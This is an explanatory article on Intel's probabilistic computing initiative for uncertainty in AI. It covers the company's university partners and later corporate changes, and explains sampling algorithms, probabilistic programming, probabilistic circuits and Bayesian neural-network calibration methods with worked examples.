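# Intel's probabilistic computing initiative and its research on uncertainty in AI

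## What Intel announced in 2018 and how the programme ran

In May 2018, the American chip maker Intel announced its probabilistic computing initiative, a research effort to make AI systems represent uncertainty as probabilities and calculate with them. University groups sponsored by Intel and researchers at Intel Labs, the company's research division, worked on the problem. Intel uses "probabilistic computing" to refer to what a computer calculates, and the calculations can run on an ordinary processor or a special one.

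The initiative started from the fact that a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. An image classifier typically gives each of its categories a score, and the scores add up to 100%. If a picture shows something that fits none of the categories, the classifier still has to divide the 100% among them, and one wrong category may get nearly all of it. Intel warns in an overview of its in-house research that such mistakes can be catastrophic in robots and autonomous vehicles. For example, if a car's vision software labels an obstacle as a shadow with a score of 99%, the software that steers the car has no basis for braking.

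A second shortcoming is that the computer cannot account for things it cannot see. *Probabilistic computing takes artificial intelligence to the next step* (Mayberry, 2018), the editorial that announced the programme, gives the example of a ball that rolls into a residential street. A human driver stops because a child is probably following it. A car's vision system could detect the ball and report an accurate confidence score for it, and the car could still drive on. To anticipate the child, the computer needs some model of how balls end up in streets, which better confidence scores would not provide.

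### Uncertainty and Bayes' rule

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty (also called aleatoric) comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. If fog hides half of a road sign in a photograph, more training data will not recover the missing half, so the practical response is to slow the car or use a better sensor. Model uncertainty (also called epistemic) comes from what the model has not learned. A network trained only on European road signs will do badly on an Australian kangaroo sign, but training it on more examples helps. Intel's overview uses the word "uncertainty" for both.

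The kangaroo sign is also an example of out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in the model's training data. Intel says the overconfidence problem arises with such inputs.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 1% of a car's camera frames show a child near the road, a detector that reports "1%" for every frame is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which frames show a child. A model that is well calibrated on familiar images may also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

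Bayesian inference means updating a probability distribution over possible explanations in the light of evidence. Keep the car and the 1% (all the numbers here are invented), and give it a noisy detector. The detector sounds an alarm in 90% of the frames with a child and, by mistake, in 5% of the frames without one. It has just sounded. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a child is there:

$$P(\text{child} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{child})\,P(\text{child})}{P(\text{alarm})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

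The probability that a child is present after one alarm is therefore 15%, although the detector catches nine children in ten. False alarms outnumber real ones because frames without a child are 99 times as common. A second alarm would raise the probability to 77% if the detector's errors in the two frames were independent. But errors in two frames taken a tenth of a second apart, with the same glare on the same lens, are not independent, and a system that treats them as independent will become overconfident even if its arithmetic is correct.

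The same rule applies to the ball. If a ball rolls out in one frame in 50 when a child is near, and in one frame in 10,000 otherwise, then seeing one ball raises the probability that a child is near from 1% to 67%, even with no child in view.

Exact sums of this kind quickly become impractical, because the denominator has two terms with one yes-or-no unknown but can have more than a billion with 30. A common alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples. Here a program would draw random scenes that fit the evidence and calculate the share that contain a child. The estimate improves slowly. For a probability near 15%, 100 independent samples leave a typical error of about 3.6 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.36 takes 10,000. The problem is of obvious interest to Intel, which sells processors. The company describes a similar burden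 for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers, and which need several passes through the network where an ordinary one needs a single pass.

### Mayberry's call for proposals

In his editorial of 10 May 2018, Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer and the managing director of Intel Labs, argued that engineers had built computers for precise productivity tasks, while natural data is unstructured, noisy and sometimes contradictory. Computers that could handle probabilities efficiently and at scale, he wrote, would turn from "advanced computational aids" into "intelligent partners". He conceded that probabilistic computing was not new, but thought that advances in high-performance computing and deep learning might lead it into a new era.

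Mayberry also predicted that "in the next few years" research in probabilistic computing would significantly improve the reliability, security, serviceability (how easily staff can maintain and repair a system) and performance of AI systems, including hardware designed specifically for probabilistic computing. He gave no figures or baseline, so nobody can test the prediction strictly. Even on a loose reading, published papers alone would not fulfil it, because AI systems in use should have become better as a result of the research.

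To get there, Intel set up what it called the Intel Strategic Research Alliance for Probabilistic Computing and invited universities and start-ups to join in four areas:

- benchmark applications, which let researchers compare methods on the same tasks
- adversarial attack mitigations, which are defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model
- probabilistic frameworks, the software in which people write and run probabilistic models
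- software and hardware optimisation

Academic proposals were due by 25 May, fifteen days later. That is little time to write a research proposal from scratch, and Intel may already have been talking to some of the groups.

Mayberry placed this work in a history of successive waves of AI. Analytics India Magazine's *Probabilistic Computing Can Lead To Breakthroughs In Artificial Intelligence* reports his description of the first wave, "classical reasoning", which relied on logic and hand-written rules. Intel's *Beyond Today's AI* similarly describes three generations. The first was rule-based, and the second was deep learning, which handles sensing and perception, such as analysing the contents of a video frame. The third would interpret what it perceives and adapt to new situations, and Intel expected both probabilistic and neuromorphic computing to contribute to it.

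Intel blames the "brittleness" of neural networks on their literal, deterministic view of events. This is a bit loose, because classifiers do output something that looks like a probability, though it is often unreliable. The scheme also leaves out Bayesian networks, which AI researchers were already using in the 1980s. But it clearly shows what Intel thought deep learning lacked.

### Loihi, p-bits and error-prone chips

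Neuromorphic computing imitates the structure of the brain in hardware. It is easy to confuse with the 2018 programme, partly because Mayberry described neuromorphic research as the start of the same journey and reported progress on Loihi, Intel's neuromorphic research chip, including a path to 100 billion synapses on a single system in 2019.

Loihi, Intel's neuromorphic chip, dates from November 2017. According to Intel, it has 128 cores and about 130,000 artificial neurons, which fire independently of one another and send pulses whose timing carries information. Its appeal is continuous learning at very low power. These features don't establish whether its output is trustworthy, since a network of spiking neurons can be as badly calibrated as any other network. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Labs Director Talks Quantum, Probabilistic, and Neuromorphic Computing*, an interview with Rich Uhlig, who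 took over Intel Labs in December 2018, treats neuromorphic and probabilistic computing as separate projects. Probabilistic computing is the project meant to quantify uncertainty in AI.

The other source of confusion is the name, since electrical engineers also use "probabilistic computing" for machines made of p-bits, or probabilistic bits. These components fluctuate randomly between 0 and 1, with odds that the machine can adjust. *Waiting for Quantum Computing?* (BINUS University, 2021), a repost from IEEE Spectrum, is a first-hand account of p-bit research that began in 2012, six years before Intel's announcement. Lifeboat Foundation (2022) describes these machines as computers "built from purposely noisy parts" and quotes electrical engineering professor Supriyo Datta, who thinks they could compete with quantum computers on problems where all the numbers are positive.

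That line of work has continued without any visible connection to Intel's programme. UC Santa Barbara's *New Digital Design Facilitates Scalable Probabilistic Computing* credits a newer, fully digital component to the university's engineers and Tohoku University, working with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. AlphaGalileo's *New Fully Digital Design Paves the Way for Scalable Probabilistic Computing* reports that many of the design's p-bits can work in parallel without a central controller.

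An Analytics India Magazine article about Intel's plans mixes in another meaning of "probabilistic computing", which is the use of chips that run on so little energy that some of their operations may go wrong. Those chips trade accuracy for longer battery life, whereas Intel's programme sought correct calculations about uncertain things. The fields overlap, since a p-bit produces random samples and Monte Carlo methods need many of them, but progress in one is not evidence of progress in the other.

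### The universities and their tasks

Intel's *Research Is Expanding the Future*, an undated list of research centres, has an entry for the "Intel Probabilistic Computing Center". The entry lists seven institutions and the work assigned to each.

| Task | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Theory of explainable AI based on probabilistic computing | KU Leuven, UCLA |
| Computing architecture for deep learning and probabilistic AI | Duke, KU Leuven |
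| Programming models that combine neural networks with probabilistic inference | Northeastern, MIT |
| Benchmarks and tools for evaluating Bayesian deep networks | Oxford |
| Applications to human intent estimation | CIMAT |

Explainable AI means systems whose outputs people can trace back to reasons. Human intent estimation means working out from a person's movements what they are about to do, which a robot needs to know to help at an assembly bench. CIMAT is a mathematics research centre in Mexico.

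The 2018 alliance does not appear in Intel's entry, and no center appears in Mayberry's editorial. Most likely, either the two are one programme under different names or the center resulted from the call for proposals. Three of the four areas in the call reappear in the table: benchmarks at Oxford, frameworks at Northeastern and MIT, and hardware at Duke and KU Leuven. The fourth, defence against adversarial attacks, does not, although Mayberry had listed security among the expected gains. Intel's own researchers did some security work, including a paper on detecting poisoned training data. The table also includes explainable AI and intent estimation, which were not in the call. Mayberry had invited start-ups, but none are listed.

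Neither the editorial nor the entry gives a budget, a start date or an end date. The closest available figure is Intel's total funding for university research in every field, from new transistor materials to cryptography, and the company's pages give different figures for it. Intel's partnerships page listed about $100 million a year in April 2026. *The Future Begins Here*, the home page of Intel Labs, listed about $50 million in July 2026. Neither total is broken down in enough detail to work out the share of a seven-member center.

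Intel's older list also has a section for "graduated" centers, those that had finished or were about to. The ones with full dates ran for three to six years. As a rough guess, a center that opened in 2018 would have closed between 2021 and 2024 if it followed the same pattern. The probabilistic computing center was not in that section, so it was presumably still active when Intel compiled the list.

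### Awards, new priorities and job cuts

In 2021 Intel gave its Outstanding Researcher Awards to 17 academics whose university research it had sponsored. Marian Verhelst and Wannes Meert of KU Leuven and Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA shared an award titled "Probabilistic Computing". Intel praised their work for covering the whole stack, from representations and algorithms through probabilistic programming languages to an integrated circuit, with a focus on energy efficiency and throughput. Part of the work's appeal was "tractable inference", meaning the use of models that can answer questions without summing billions of terms. The main example is probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that answer certain queries exactly and quickly.

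The award is the best public evidence that Intel valued what it got from the universities, but it is the sponsor's own judgement and covers two of the seven institutions. Intel did not name the center in the citation, though the winners and their subject closely match the center's entry.

By then Mayberry, the programme's first advocate, had retired, leaving in November 2020 after 36 years at Intel (Intel, 2020). The executive in charge of Intel Labs also changed more than once. AnandTech's *The Intel Moonshot Division* reports that Intel Labs moved into Raja Koduri's division, and Intel's *Sachin Katti* later lists it among the duties of Katti, the chief technology and AI officer. Katti then left for OpenAI, according to Shanthi M's *Intel Hit By AI Brain Drain As Top Execs Depart For Rivals*.

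The center no longer appears in Intel's public lists. The April 2026 version of Intel's partnerships page lists 17 research centers, on subjects such as ferroelectric memory, chip packaging and very large AI models, but none on probabilistic computing. It still lists the neuromorphic research community. The only MIT entry on Intel's page of academic collaborations is a laboratory for data systems. The April 2026 page has no section for finished centers, so the center's absence suggests that the programme ended but doesn't show when or why.

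In May 2026 Intel appointed Pushkar Ranade as chief technology officer and gave him four emerging areas to develop: quantum computing, neuromorphic computing, photonics and novel materials. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive since March 2025, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new silicon architecture, possibly neuromorphic. Tan's benchmark is the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Of the two research directions that Mayberry promoted together in 2018, only the one about energy remains in Intel's stated plans.

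All this happened during large job cuts. In a message titled *Steps in the Right Direction*, Tan planned to cut Intel's headcount by about 15% and reported that the company had already removed about half of its management layers. The workforce fell 22%, from 108,900 in December 2024 to about 85,100 a year later, according to CRN's *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results*. The cuts continued through 2026, and Shilov (2026), in *Intel continues layoffs with cuts to its IT department*, puts the total reduction under Tan at 27,800.

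It is hard to tell how much of this fell on Intel Labs. In July 2025 Intel said the division had over 700 staff. A year later the Labs home page still described a global research organisation but gave no staff number. Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* (2026) reports that Intel was closing its laboratories for AI agents and inference optimisation in Israel and laying off all 13 employees. That group had worked for about a decade on language models and on running them efficiently on Intel processors, so it was not part of the uncertainty research, but its closure shows that AI research was not exempt from cuts.

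Omesh Tickoo led the Intel Labs team that did the in-house work on uncertainty. His Intel profile still lists probabilistic computing as an interest. The newest publication on the profile dates from February 2020, but the profile seems out of date, since the team's later work includes software that Intel released to the public. Globes does not mention Tickoo's group, and it is unclear whether the cuts affected it.

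## University research on sampling, probabilistic programs and hardware

### Rolling loaded dice at MIT

Monte Carlo methods require many random choices among options with unequal probabilities, like rolls of a loaded die. In 2020, MIT researchers published the Fast Loaded Dice Roller, a fast method for making such choices with exactly the specified probabilities. The paper has no acknowledgements, but Intel's *How Rolling Loaded Dice Will Change the Future of AI* credits the Intel Probabilistic Computing Center with funding and collaborating with the MIT team.

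Javier Felip Leon of Intel Labs explains on the same page that estimates of uncertainty improve with computing time and that sampling is a bottleneck. Vikash Mansinghka, who runs MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, told MIT News that inference can need hundreds of thousands of times more random numbers than simulation. This is partly because inference has to find the runs of a model that fit the evidence, and most don't, while a simulation only has to run the model forward.

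A computer starts from random bits, which are as good as fair coin flips. Suppose it has to return A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 4/5. In 1976 Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao found the method that needs the fewest flips on average. Here it works as follows: flip up to four times and stop at the first heads. If that was flip one or two, return B, and if it was flip three or four, return A. After four tails, start again. This takes 2 flips on average. No method can average fewer flips than the entropy of the distribution,

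$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

which is 0.72 bits in this example, and Knuth and Yao's method always stays within 2 bits of that limit.

The method can need a lot of memory because its rules come from the binary digits of the probabilities. In binary, 1/5 is 0.00110011… and 4/5 is 0.11001100…, so the pattern repeats after four digits and four levels of rules are enough. Other fractions take far longer to repeat. *The Fast Loaded Dice Roller* (Saad, Freer and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the probabilities are whole-number weights divided by their sum $m$, the rules can need $m-1$ levels, although writing down each weight takes only about $\log_2 m$ bits. The memory can therefore be exponential in the size of the input. *Efficient Rejection Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range* (Draper and Saad, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the optimal method needs about $5.6 \times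 10^{104}$ levels to draw the number of successes in 50 trials, each with a 61 in 500 chance of success.

The MIT algorithm avoids this by padding the weights:

1. Write the probabilities as whole-number weights. For A and B these are 1 and 4, with a sum of 5.
2. Add a dummy option that brings the sum up to a power of two. A dummy weight of 3 brings it to 8, so the probabilities become 1/8, 4/8 and 3/8.
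3. Choose among the three options by Knuth and Yao's method. This is now cheap in memory, because the binary digits of eighths end after three places.
4. If the dummy comes up, start again.

Restarting does not distort the result, since A and B keep their ratio of 1 to 4. Each try ends after one flip half of the time, after two flips a quarter of the time and otherwise after three, which makes 1.75 flips on average. Five tries in eight succeed, so the algorithm needs 1.6 tries:

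$$\frac{8}{5} \times 1.75 = 2.8 \text{ bits.}$$

That is 0.8 bits more than the optimal method uses. In exchange, the decision tree for $n$ options has at most $2(n+1)\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ nodes, so its size grows linearly with the size of the input. For the 50 trials, the tree has 449 levels and fewer than 47,000 nodes.

Saad and colleagues also prove that the average number of flips is always less than $H(p) + 6$. Because $m$ is more than half of the padded total, the algorithm needs fewer than two tries on average. Each try wastes less than 2 bits, so the tries together waste at most 4 bits on average. Determining whether the dummy came up adds at most 2 more.

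Five years later Draper and Saad proved that this 6-bit bound is the lowest possible for the original algorithm. The algorithm uses 3.9 bits more than the entropy for weights of 2 and 7 and 4.8 more for weights of 2 and 15, and the excess approaches 6 as the series continues. The excess is large because the weights add up to just over a power of two, so almost half of the tries fail.

Their improved version, the Amplified Loaded Dice Roller, multiplies the weights before padding them. In the example, it uses a total of 64 instead of 8 and multiplies the weights by 12, which gives 12 and 48 and leaves 4 for the dummy. One try in 16 fails, and the average number of random bits used per sample falls from 2.8 to 2, the optimum. For every distribution, this average stays below $H(p) + 2$, and the tree is only about twice as deep as before. Saad had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, and the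 paper acknowledges funding from the US National Science Foundation, so it is a successor to the Intel-funded work rather than part of it.

In the original tests, the Fast Loaded Dice Roller was 2 to 10 times faster than several other exact methods. It used up to 10,000 times less memory than Knuth and Yao's method and took less than 1.5 times as long. Saad and colleagues also compared it with the usual method in software libraries, which draws a high-precision random number for every choice and gives slightly inexact probabilities. For a million choices among 1,000 options, the Fast Loaded Dice Roller took 3.7 to 8.7 milliseconds to generate the random bits, depending on the distribution's entropy, while the usual method took 21.5 milliseconds.

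In *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, Zilken, Batz and colleagues (2025) formally proved that the program returns every option with the requested probability, whatever the weights. Tests could not have established this because there are infinitely many possible inputs. The proof uses a statement about the probabilities of the program's internal states that remains true after each pass through its loop.

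The algorithm's design is hard to fault, but its benefit to an AI system depends on how much of the system's time goes into drawing random numbers. If the share is 10%, a sampler that is ten times faster saves 9% of the total time. Even if sampling takes all the time, drawing ten times as many samples reduces the typical error by only about two thirds.

### Gen and programmable inference

Even with better random-number hardware, a computer needs software to determine which samples to draw. MIT's probabilistic programming system, Gen, does this. The user writes a probabilistic program, which is code that describes a random process, and enters the observed outcomes. Gen then infers the hidden causes.

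The ball in the street can be written as a very small probabilistic program. The program randomly draws whether a child is near (a 1% chance) and then whether a ball rolls out (1 in 50 with a child, 1 in 10,000 without). The user reports a ball and asks how likely it is that a child is near. Bayes' rule gives 67%. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the program many times, keep the runs in which a ball appeared, and count how many of those include a child. But a ball appears in only about one run in 3,300, so a million runs leave about 300 to count.

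A user who knows something about the problem can do better. For example, the user can have the system assume a child in half of the runs, take the ball as given, and correct for both choices with a weight. A run with a child then gets a weight of

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5} \times 0.02 = 0.0004,$$

and a run without one gets 0.000198. The runs with a child make up 67% of the total weight, as they should, and no run is wasted. This technique is called importance sampling, and the deliberately skewed guess is called a proposal.

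"Programmable inference" means that users can write such strategies themselves instead of accepting one built-in method. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) made it central to the design they presented in *Gen*, because existing systems tended to be either flexible or fast, but not both. Gen offers a small set of operations on any model, such as running it with some values fixed, scoring a set of values, or changing a few values and updating the score. Users combine these into their own algorithms and can use different methods for different unknowns.

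According to a June 2019 article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Gen is built into the programming language Julia, and a short Gen program can infer the 3-D pose of a human body by combining computer graphics, deep learning and random sampling. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work, according to the article, and Intel was a collaborator that was using Gen to infer the 3-D pose of objects from its depth-camera data.

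Intel's Probabilistic Computing Center, along with other funders, did support a later system for the same kind of task, which Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021) describe in *3DP3*. They thank Felip Leon for a prototype of the software that renders depth images, and Omesh Tickoo, who led Intel's own uncertainty research, for discussions.

3DP3 is a Gen program that models how a scene produces a depth image. It places objects in a scene, some of them lying flat on others, and renders what a depth camera would record. To infer the scene from a real depth image, the system starts with an estimate of each object's position and orientation, which can come from a neural network. It then proposes random changes, such as shifting a box or placing a clamp on the box instead of the table. It accepts or rejects each change according to how well the rendered image matches the real one and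 how plausible the scene is. The system learns each object's shape beforehand from five synthetic images.

The researchers compared it with DenseFusion, a neural network for pose estimation that also supplied the first estimates in this test. The table shows how often the estimate was within half a centimetre of the truth for some of the 21 objects in a standard set of real images.

| Object | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contacts between objects | DenseFusion |
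|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 93% | 87% | 50% |
| Scissors | 75% | 69% | 20% |
| Large clamp | 68% | 64% | 25% |
| Mug | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Tuna can | 81% | 80% | 91% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing rendered and real images, and knowledge about contacts adds a few points. With a looser limit of 2 centimetres, the two systems are nearly equal. The network still does better on a few objects, including the tuna can.

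A second test used synthetic images with new viewpoints and partly hidden objects. DenseFusion located the sugar box to within half a centimetre in 98% of the real images, but in only 17% of the synthetic images that showed it alone on a table. 3DP3, this time without the network's first estimates, fell from 100% to 90%. Intel was hoping for this kind of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, though synthetic depth images probably suit a system that works by rendering them. When another object partly hid the sugar box, 3DP3 located it this precisely in only 2% of images and DenseFusion in 6%.

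However, 3DP3 ran about 20 times slower than the network. The tests also measured only the accuracy of the poses. 3DP3 works with probabilities throughout, but a robot's designer can't tell from the accuracy figures whether those probabilities are well calibrated.

### Neural networks as guessers at Northeastern

A person chose the proposal in the ball example. Nobody can write a good proposal by hand for a video with several moving objects, but a neural network can learn to generate likely positions from the frames. Stites, Zimmermann and colleagues built a system at Northeastern that learns proposals this way, described in *Learning Proposals for Probabilistic Programs with Inference Combinators* (2021). They thank Intel, 3M, DARPA and others, but do not name the center.

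Their system has four building blocks, which they call combinators:

- "propose" uses the samples from one program as guesses for another and calculates the weights
- "compose" feeds the output of one program into the next
- "extend" adds auxiliary variables to the model, which some strategies need for their bookkeeping
- "resample" copies samples with large weights and drops those with small ones

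Programmers who write such algorithms from scratch can easily get the weights wrong, and the program still produces plausible numbers. Stites and colleagues proved that every permitted combination of the four blocks gives correct weights. The weighted average therefore approaches the right answer as the number of samples grows. This holds even if the network's predictions are poor, as long as it assigns some probability to every possible outcome.

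This approach is attractive because the network affects the speed while the mathematics guarantees correct results, though only for very large numbers of samples. If the network almost never produces the true explanation, a few hundred samples may all give the same wrong one, and the result will look certain.

In the first of two experiments, the system had to draw points from a distribution with eight clusters arranged in a circle. The measure was effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is equivalent to. With eight intermediate steps, an earlier method reached 295 and the best version of the new method reached 965. Most of the difference came from resampling, since the same version without it reached 481.

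The second experiment tracked objects in simulated videos without labelled examples. It used a method that Wu, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) had developed at Northeastern in *Amortized Population Gibbs Samplers with Neural Sufficient Statistics*. The networks estimate one group of unknowns at a time, such as the objects' positions, while holding the others, such as their appearance, fixed. They then move on to the next group, and repeat. Programming this from scratch is difficult even for experts, but with combinators it takes about a dozen lines.

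For videos of three objects over ten frames, the method scored −2,267, where higher is better. A standard method that guesses everything at once scored −5,247 with the same number of samples, and an improved version of it scored −5,137 with 20 times the computation. Ten rounds with 20 samples beat two rounds with 100, which scored −2,849, so repetition mattered more than the number of samples. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives to the video and its explanation together. It measures how well the model fits and gives little information about calibration.

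### Probabilistic circuits and chips

Sampling gives approximate answers, whereas probabilistic circuits can give exact ones. The ball and the child fit into a circuit with two variables:

$$0.01\,c\,(0.02\,b + 0.98\,\bar b) + 0.99\,\bar c\,(0.0001\,b + 0.9999\,\bar b)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if a child is near and 0 if not, and $\bar c$ is the reverse. The variables $b$ and $\bar b$ work the same way for a ball. The circuit gives the probability of a child and a ball together as 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

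If the camera sees a ball but nobody knows whether there is a child, setting both $c$ and $\bar c$ to 1 makes the circuit add the two cases, which gives 0.000299, the probability of a ball. Dividing 0.0002 by this gives 67%, as before. If the ball detector is broken, setting both $b$ and $\bar b$ to 1 turns each bracket into 1, and the probability of a child returns to 1%. The circuit therefore handles missing inputs without guesses, whereas users of an ordinary neural network have to fill each gap with a guessed number, such as the average value.

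A circuit covers every combination of the missing values in a single pass, even with thousands of variables. The parts it multiplies must have no variables in common, and the parts it adds must cover the same variables. These rules let the sum over all combinations split into many small sums, one for each input. They also mean that some distributions that a less restricted model can represent compactly would need an enormous circuit. The answers are exact only for the distribution in the circuit. If a child is actually nearby 5% of the time but the circuit contains 1%, its answer will be wrong.

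Circuits are also hard to run well on ordinary processors. Chip makers have spent years optimising their products for the big, regular matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network. But the connections in a circuit are often irregular, so a processor can spend more time fetching numbers than calculating with them. The numbers can also become too small for the standard 64-bit format, which rounds a product of 1,100 factors of one half to zero.

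This helps to explain why Intel wanted computer architects in the programme. In its citation for the 2021 award to the KU Leuven and UCLA researchers, Intel gave no figures for their chip's energy use, speed or accuracy, so it is unclear how much better the chip was than an ordinary processor. Intel said the research also made it possible to simulate quantum systems efficiently. Intel lists no results for Duke's share of the hardware work.

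The loaded dice method is well suited to sampling chips. The improved version by Draper and Saad uses only integer arithmetic, so it can run on small devices without a floating-point unit. It takes longer to set up than the alias method, the usual choice in software libraries, but then draws samples faster in many cases. The advantage is larger when random bits take more computation to generate, as they do with a cryptographically secure generator.

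## Intel's methods for measuring a neural network's uncertainty

Omesh Tickoo's team at Intel Labs tried to measure how far users can trust each answer from neural networks that classify images, video and sound. Some of the team's methods use Bayesian neural networks, which take a lot of computation to train and run. The others use deep-feature modelling, which takes much less computation and adds a check to an already trained network.

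### How a Bayesian neural network works

A Bayesian neural network usually represents each weight as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, such as 0.3 and 0.05. The curve should be wide when many different values of the weight fit the training data.

Training starts from a prior, which is a distribution that describes plausible weights before the network has seen any data. Bayes' rule would then give the updated distribution, but the calculation has to cover every combination of values of perhaps millions of weights. Variational inference replaces it with an optimisation problem. It adjusts the bell curves $q(w)$ to maximise

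$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\log p(y \mid x, w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right].$$

The left-hand term measures the fit to the data. It is the average log probability of the correct answers $y$ for the inputs $x$ when the program draws the weights from their curves. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving away from the prior $p(w)$. For one weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, the penalty is

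$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

If the prior has a mean of 0, the penalty for a curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05 is 2.54. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.1 reduces the penalty to 1.85. Training therefore keeps the narrower curve only if it improves the fit by more than 0.69.

To classify an image, the program runs the network many times, each time with a newly drawn set of weights. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates model uncertainty. For example, a network may have to tell an obstacle from a shadow. If every pass gives each option a probability of 50%, this indicates data uncertainty, meaning that the image is ambiguous. If half of the passes give 99% to the obstacle and the other half give 99% to the shadow, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is model uncertainty because the answer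 depends on which weights were drawn. A standard measure of model uncertainty is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the single passes. It is 0 bits in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second.

Storing a mean and a standard deviation for every weight roughly doubles the number of parameters. The repeated passes through the network are a bigger burden. Intel's experiments used 40 or 128 passes per prediction, although fewer were sometimes enough. Intel reports that an optimised implementation of Bayesian inference on mixed hardware ran 200 times faster than "traditional server platforms", but does not name the task or the processors.

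The method is also only an approximation. It usually treats the weights as independent and considers only those near one good solution, although very different weights might fit the data equally well. The network can therefore remain overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. A deep ensemble addresses this more directly by training several ordinary networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions.

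### Starting from a trained network

Large Bayesian networks are hard to train because nobody knows what a sensible prior for millions of weights looks like. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, took the prior from an ordinary network:

1. Train an ordinary network with the same architecture.
2. Centre the prior for each weight on the trained value, with a standard deviation of 1.
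3. Start each bell curve at the trained value too. In large networks, make its initial width proportional to the size of the weight.
4. Train the Bayesian network with the usual variational objective.

The table shows the accuracy for some of their tasks. The parameter counts are for the Bayesian networks.

| Task | Parameters | Ordinary network | Bayesian, random start | Bayesian, trained start |
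|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in video (UCF-101) | 170.8 million | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 144.3 million | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 million | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.4 million | 92.1% | 90.6% | 92.3% |

When training started from random weights, the two largest networks learned almost nothing. Accuracy on the video task was 2.9%, which is close to guessing among its 101 categories. Starting from trained weights solved this, and the Bayesian networks became slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that their method guarantees successful training, but seven successful networks are not enough to support that claim.

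Strictly speaking, a prior should not depend on the data, but this one comes from the same data used in the Bayesian training. Counting evidence twice tends to cause overconfidence. The effect is probably small here because the prior is so wide. In the example above, moving its centre from 0 to 0.3 reduces the penalty only from 2.54 to 2.50. This also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the good starting point and little from the prior. The published comparison changes both together, so their effects can't be separated.

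*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examines how weights are distributed in networks trained the ordinary way and bases its priors only on the general shape of that distribution. Early layers have more extreme weights than a bell curve would predict, and priors with a more suitable shape improved classification.

Apart from a medical benchmark, the evidence for better uncertainty estimates comes mainly from tests on unfamiliar inputs. Krishnan and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers and other objects, and the video network on clips from another collection. Uncertainty was higher for both sets of unfamiliar inputs. In a test that mixed handwritten digits with unfamiliar letters, accuracy at a given confidence level was higher than with ensembles or with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network in each pass. These tests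 show that the uncertainty estimates rank inputs usefully, but they don't measure overall calibration.

### Rewarding certainty only when it is justified

Training data contain the correct label for an image but no correct level of uncertainty to learn from. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, used accuracy as a substitute. They count an answer as certain if the entropy of the predicted probabilities is below a threshold, and sort the answers into four groups. Suppose 100 predictions divide as follows:

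| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong | 5 | 15 |

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score is the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain:

$$\mathrm{AvU} = \frac{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}{n_{AC} + n_{AU} + n_{IC} + n_{IU}} = \frac{70 + 15}{70 + 10 + 5 + 15} = \frac{85}{100}$$

$A$ and $I$ stand for accurate and inaccurate, and $C$ and $U$ for certain and uncertain. A network that gave the same answers but was certain of all of them would score 80, only 5 points less than 85. The separate rates are more informative. Of the 75 certain answers, 93% are right, and the network was uncertain about 75% of its mistakes.

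The training loss is $-\log(\mathrm{AvU})$, which is 0.16 in this example and would be 0 for a perfect score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which usually leave the counts unchanged, so Krishnan and Tickoo replaced the counts with sums that change smoothly. If $p$ is the confidence in the chosen answer and $u$ is the entropy, a right and certain answer adds $p(1-\tanh u)$ to its group's sum, and a wrong and certain one adds $(1-p)(1-\tanh u)$.

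Because of the second expression, the most confident mistakes barely affect this loss. With two categories, a mistake made with 99% confidence adds only about 0.01 to the "wrong and certain" group, while one made with 70% confidence would add about 0.14 if it still counted as certain. The standard loss, which remains part of the training objective, does penalise the most confident mistakes heavily. Training with both losses worked in the experiments, but the formula does not fully match the idea behind it.

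The researchers first trained the network for a few rounds on the standard objective alone. They then set the uncertainty threshold halfway between the average uncertainty of right answers and that of wrong ones, and added the new loss with a weight of 3. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they also started from a trained network, as in their earlier work.

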